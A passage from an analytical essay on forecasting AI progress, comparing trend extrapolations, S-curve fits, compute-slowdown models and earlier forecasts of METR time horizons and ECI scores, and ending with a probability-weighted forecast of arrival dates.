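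Slower growth in spending directly lowers the pace. Suppose training compute grows 2.9-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which together produce the 14 points. If compute growth fell to 1.7-fold a year, half the old rate on a logarithmic scale, the pace would drop to about 11 points. But research also needs compute for experiments, so algorithmic progress could slow too. If growth in algorithmic efficiency also halved on that scale, the pace would drop to 7 points.

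A new method can change the rate of progress with little warning. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the length of task that models can complete grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year afterwards. A forecaster who extended the old trend for two years would have predicted a ninefold increase instead of a hundredfold one. The essay predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but task length was still growing tenfold a year in November 2026.

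Feedback is hard to see at first. Suppose the ECI's annual gain grows by a fifth every year. The index gains 14 points in the first year, the same as in the straight-line forecast. After three years it has gained 51 points instead of 42, and after five years 104 instead of 70.

### Looking back at earlier forecasts

*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated how much better language models would get at programming if developers simply spent more on training. It extended a curve that OpenAI had fitted to its own models' results on a set of short programming problems. On that curve, a model costing $10 million would solve about 64% of the problems, and one costing $100 million, the assumed cost of GPT-4, about 74%. A trillion-dollar model would solve just over 91%, so spending 10,000 times as much as on GPT-4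 would cut the failure rate only from about 26% to 9%.

Yet Lohn pointed out that a version of GPT-4 that developers had adapted for programming already solved 94.4%, and concluded that inventive uses of existing models were adding more than scale was. The curve held methods fixed, so it did not forecast what the whole field would achieve. It also understated the returns for some users. For example, a project that needs ten such programs to all work has a 5% chance of success at a 74% pass rate and a 39% chance at 91%.

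Other forecasters expected gains sooner than they came. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled fairly compelling arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring time horizons of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes that month, and models passed eight hours about six months later. Horizons had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically, so progress had sped up, but without a very large jump.

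Forecasters can also overreact to new data. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and gave a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. METR then measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In a February essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a maximum of 27 hours. That figure comes from new tasks, so the comparison is not exact, but the original forecast looks much better than the revision.

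METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute in which 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in general forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance that growth in effective compute would triple, with effective compute multiplying by as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the specialists and 8% among the superforecasters.

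How much progress this requires depends on how one measures the earlier period. If effective compute grew 13.5-fold a year, it would have to rise six-million-fold in two years, which corresponds to about 100 ECI points. But the ECI rose by only about 8 points a year before April 2024, and six years at that pace is about 50 points. The index gained about 34 points in the two years to November 2026, and would gain about 45 in two years at its pace since March 2026. The event therefore looks fairly close if it requires 50 points, but remote if it requires 100. Under METR's definition, a hypothetical panel of experts would decide whether it had happened by comparing the economic value of models.

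The survey also asked participants what would change their forecasts. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, while the specialists' would barely change, to 20.5%. Superhuman results on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would not change either group's forecasts much, because many participants already expected such results by 2027. The sample is small, but these medians suggest that the two groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would manage long projects. A horizon of 27 hours is still far short of a working month.

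The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, made a clearer forecasting error. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. They now expect an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Previously, the most bullish of them had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

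That is a large change to base mainly on one assessment, which METR itself says is compatible with an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If such a report is five times as likely when the 1.7-fold effect is real as when it is not, a forecaster who fully trusted the old model would raise the probability from 4% to only 17%. A bigger change makes sense only for someone who also trusts the model less, as Lifland and colleagues do. They looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. When they kept only the model's runs that matched the new estimate, the median date for replacing human researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

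These misses err in both directions, so they support widening the ranges more than moving every date earlier or later. They are also weak evidence about whose long-term view is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much AI systems with those scores will change research or the economy.

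### Did the curve turn in 2025?

An S-shaped curve looks exponential until it nears its turning point, after which growth slows and approaches a ceiling. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that time horizons may follow such a curve. They fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 leading models released between 2019 and November 2025 and found a turning point on 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential trend.

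That comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues measured errors in time, whereas METR fitted its trend to the logarithm of time. A 20% error is 24 minutes for a model with a two-hour horizon but only 24 seconds for one with a two-minute horizon. When the errors are squared, the first counts 3,600 times as much as the second, so the fit depends almost entirely on the newest models. The S-curve also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems and present their result as a plausible alternative, not a refutation.

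They support it with a second model, in which overall capability is the product of two parts:

time horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + reasoning ability)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow their own S-curve, with fitted turning points in November 2024 and June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several such curves keeps growing quickly until the last one turns, provided the turning points are spaced out in time. On this view, the steady trend came from a series of new methods, each taking over as gains from the previous one ran out, and growth will stop if no new method arrives.

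METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two reasons for rejecting S-curves. Growth had shown no sign of slowing, and when all the data come from the early part of a curve, tiny changes in the data can produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

Later data are strong evidence against a turning point in June 2025. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. The best models had horizons of about two hours in mid-2025, which implies a ceiling of about four hours. In December 2025, before the paper came out, METR published a measurement of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Kinniment and colleagues report a horizon of 27 hours, almost seven times the implied ceiling.

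The two-part model has held up somewhat better, because its forecast departs from METR's trend only after July 2026. But it predicted a plateau soon after that, and horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months in November. The more general claim, that continued growth depends on new methods, could still be true.

Measurement errors probably don't explain the continued growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

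Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, a range the best models passed through in 2023 and 2024. Above 30 minutes, each doubling adds real difficulty, so growth should have slowed if the models had been improving at a constant rate. Growth sped up instead, which makes a plateau even less likely.

Horizons could still exaggerate progress at real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the horizons predicted from models' ECI scores are 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google, and Naam finds that the gap is growing.

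As a rough check, applying METR's formula to OpenAI's published success rates gives a 50% horizon on real work of about 50 minutes in March 2026 and 2.2 hours in October, which is a doubling every five months. This growth is also fast, but the October figure is only about a twelfth of the best benchmark horizon. Closing that gap at the same rate would take a year and a half, so anyone who treats benchmark horizons as workplace performance will expect automation much too early.

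### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculate the effect of a slowdown in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute and that better methods come only from experimental compute. If training compute and experimental compute grow in proportion, then:

growth of time horizon = s × (1 + r) × growth of compute

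All growth rates are in natural-log units. The elasticity s is the percentage gain in time horizon from one percent more training compute with methods held fixed. The returns to research (r) add the gain from better methods. If s and r stay constant, nobody needs to know either of them to make a forecast:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

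Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of time horizons. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in the press, in which compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. Models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than on the past trend.

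A slowdown delays distant milestones more because more of the growth they need comes after it begins. Suppose horizons start at 27 hours in November 2026 and double every 3.6 months, and compute growth halves at the start of 2028. Horizons would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in September 2027, before the slowdown. They would reach a working year, 2,000 hours, in mid-2029 instead of autumn 2028. Even if horizons went back to doubling every seven months, they would reach a working month in mid-2028, so the 2033 date already looks too late.

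To test whether s is constant, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated s at about 0.45. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they corrected for large models that had trained on too little data for their size. But the gains levelled off slightly at the top. With a curve that allows for this, the projected delay in reaching week-long tasks is seven years instead of two.

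The forecast depends more on whether compute is the only research input that matters. Adding human researchers to the model as an input changes little, since halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI systems that do research could change much more, but the model assumes that self-sustaining acceleration won't happen. Its delays therefore assume that extra AI labour achieves little without extra chips. If AI labour did cause most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, as METR believes, the true delays would be shorter.

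### How long can spending keep growing?

If OpenAI's compute spending kept tripling every year from the $50 billion committed for 2026, it would reach $450 billion in 2028 and about $4 trillion in 2030, or around 3% of world output for one company. Growth at this rate has to end within a few years unless AI greatly enlarges the economy first. Revenue at AI companies has also been tripling, but from a smaller base, so investors and lenders have had to fund the rest of the spending.

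Running costs are another limit. Lohn estimated that when developers balance model size and data in the standard way, the cost of running a model grows with the square root of its training cost, so a model that costs a hundred times as much to train costs ten times as much to run. This gives companies a strong reason to build smaller models and improve them in other ways.

Lohn believed these pressures had already begun to slow the growth of training compute by 2023. The gaps between OpenAI's first four GPT models had lengthened from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, and a bent line fitted the largest training runs better than a straight one. Lohn may have been partly right about single training runs, since GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. But total budgets kept growing, because companies spent more on experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers.

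Financial limits were therefore not holding down total spending in 2026, although they may have changed what companies bought. The forecasters in METR's pilot agreed that growth in physical compute was unlikely to speed up much. OpenAI's 2025 projections suggest that this growth will slow from about 2028, but the company has good reason to revise them as its revenue and access to credit change.

### A forecast with several possible paths

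A forecaster can allow for all these possibilities by giving each a probability. Take jumps first, and suppose that they arrive at random at an average rate of 0.2 a year, or one every five years. The chance of at least one within three years is:

1 − e^(−0.2 × 3) = 45%

The rate is an assumption. At 0.1 a year the chance would be 26%, and at 0.4 it would be 70%. The record of other technologies gives little guidance, because it mostly covers jumps worth decades of progress. Suppose each jump in AI is worth 14 ECI points, which is a year of progress at the recent pace and somewhat more than the gain from reasoning models or Claude Mythos Preview.

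The observed trend of 14 points a year already includes past jumps, so adding such jumps to it would count them twice and only bring dates forward. To keep the same long-run average, the smooth part of the trend has to be 14 − 0.2 × 14, or 11.2 points a year. A target 42 points away, which the simple trend would reach in three years, then takes 3.75 years if no jump occurs and 2.5 years if one occurs early. Allowing for jumps therefore makes both earlier and later dates possible without changing the average pace.

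Changes in the pace itself widen the range of possible outcomes further. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the smooth pace stays at 11.2 points a year, a 20% chance that a spending slowdown halves it, and a 20% chance that feedback doubles it. Assume also that the probability of jumps is the same in all three cases. The table gives the chance of reaching the target.

| Years from now | Simple trend | Trend with jumps | Jumps, slowdown and feedback |
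|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 6% | 24% |
| 3 | 100% | 45% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The median stays at about three years, but the 80% range widens from 2.5–3.75 years with jumps alone to 1.9–5 years with all three possibilities. A government or company that prepares only for the median date would be at least a year late in about a quarter of cases.

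The early dates depend mostly on the weight given to feedback. Moving 20 percentage points of weight from the usual pace to feedback raises the chance of arrival within two years from 24% to 43%. The feedback case is also mild because it only doubles the pace, while many simulations in which AI replaces every researcher fit three or more years of progress into one. Nobody knows which ECI score would correspond to general AI. The simple trend would reach the target a year earlier if it were 28 points away instead of 42, and a year later if it were 56 points away.

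### What should change the weights

Faster progress is not in itself evidence that progress will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's findings strongly support the belief that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately support the belief that this will set off an intelligence explosion, which depends on how strong the feedback loop is with a fixed supply of chips.

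Davidson now rates the effect of better AI on research labour much higher than before, but still thinks a compute shortage could become severe later. Davidson adds that people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up should instead conclude that research effort produces more progress than they thought. This does not quite follow, because extra experimental compute or catching up with rivals could also explain the speed-up.

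Several observations would help to tell the possibilities apart.

| Observation | What it makes more likely |
|---|---|
| AI companies postpone data centres, or their compute budgets stop doubling each year | A slower trend |
| Compute growth slows but the ECI keeps its pace | Feedback strong enough to make up for fewer new chips |
| The price of running AI at a fixed level of performance falls faster and faster | Feedback |
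| The ECI gains more than 20 points a year for a full year, with no single model supplying most of the gain | A lasting acceleration, not a jump |
| A new design beats older ones by a wider margin each time researchers enlarge their test runs | A jump when companies use it at full scale |
| Agents inside AI companies complete month-long research projects | Feedback |
| Progress speeds up on tasks whose answers a program can't check | A broad acceleration, not one limited to software and mathematics |

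A spending slowdown should come with the most warning, since companies plan large data centres years ahead. A jump in capability may come with almost none if the company that finds the new method keeps it secret.

A single alarm justifies only a limited change in the weights. The test by Ho and colleagues has a 38% false alarm rate. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, a forecaster who had given feedback a 20% chance should raise that to only about 40% after one alarm.
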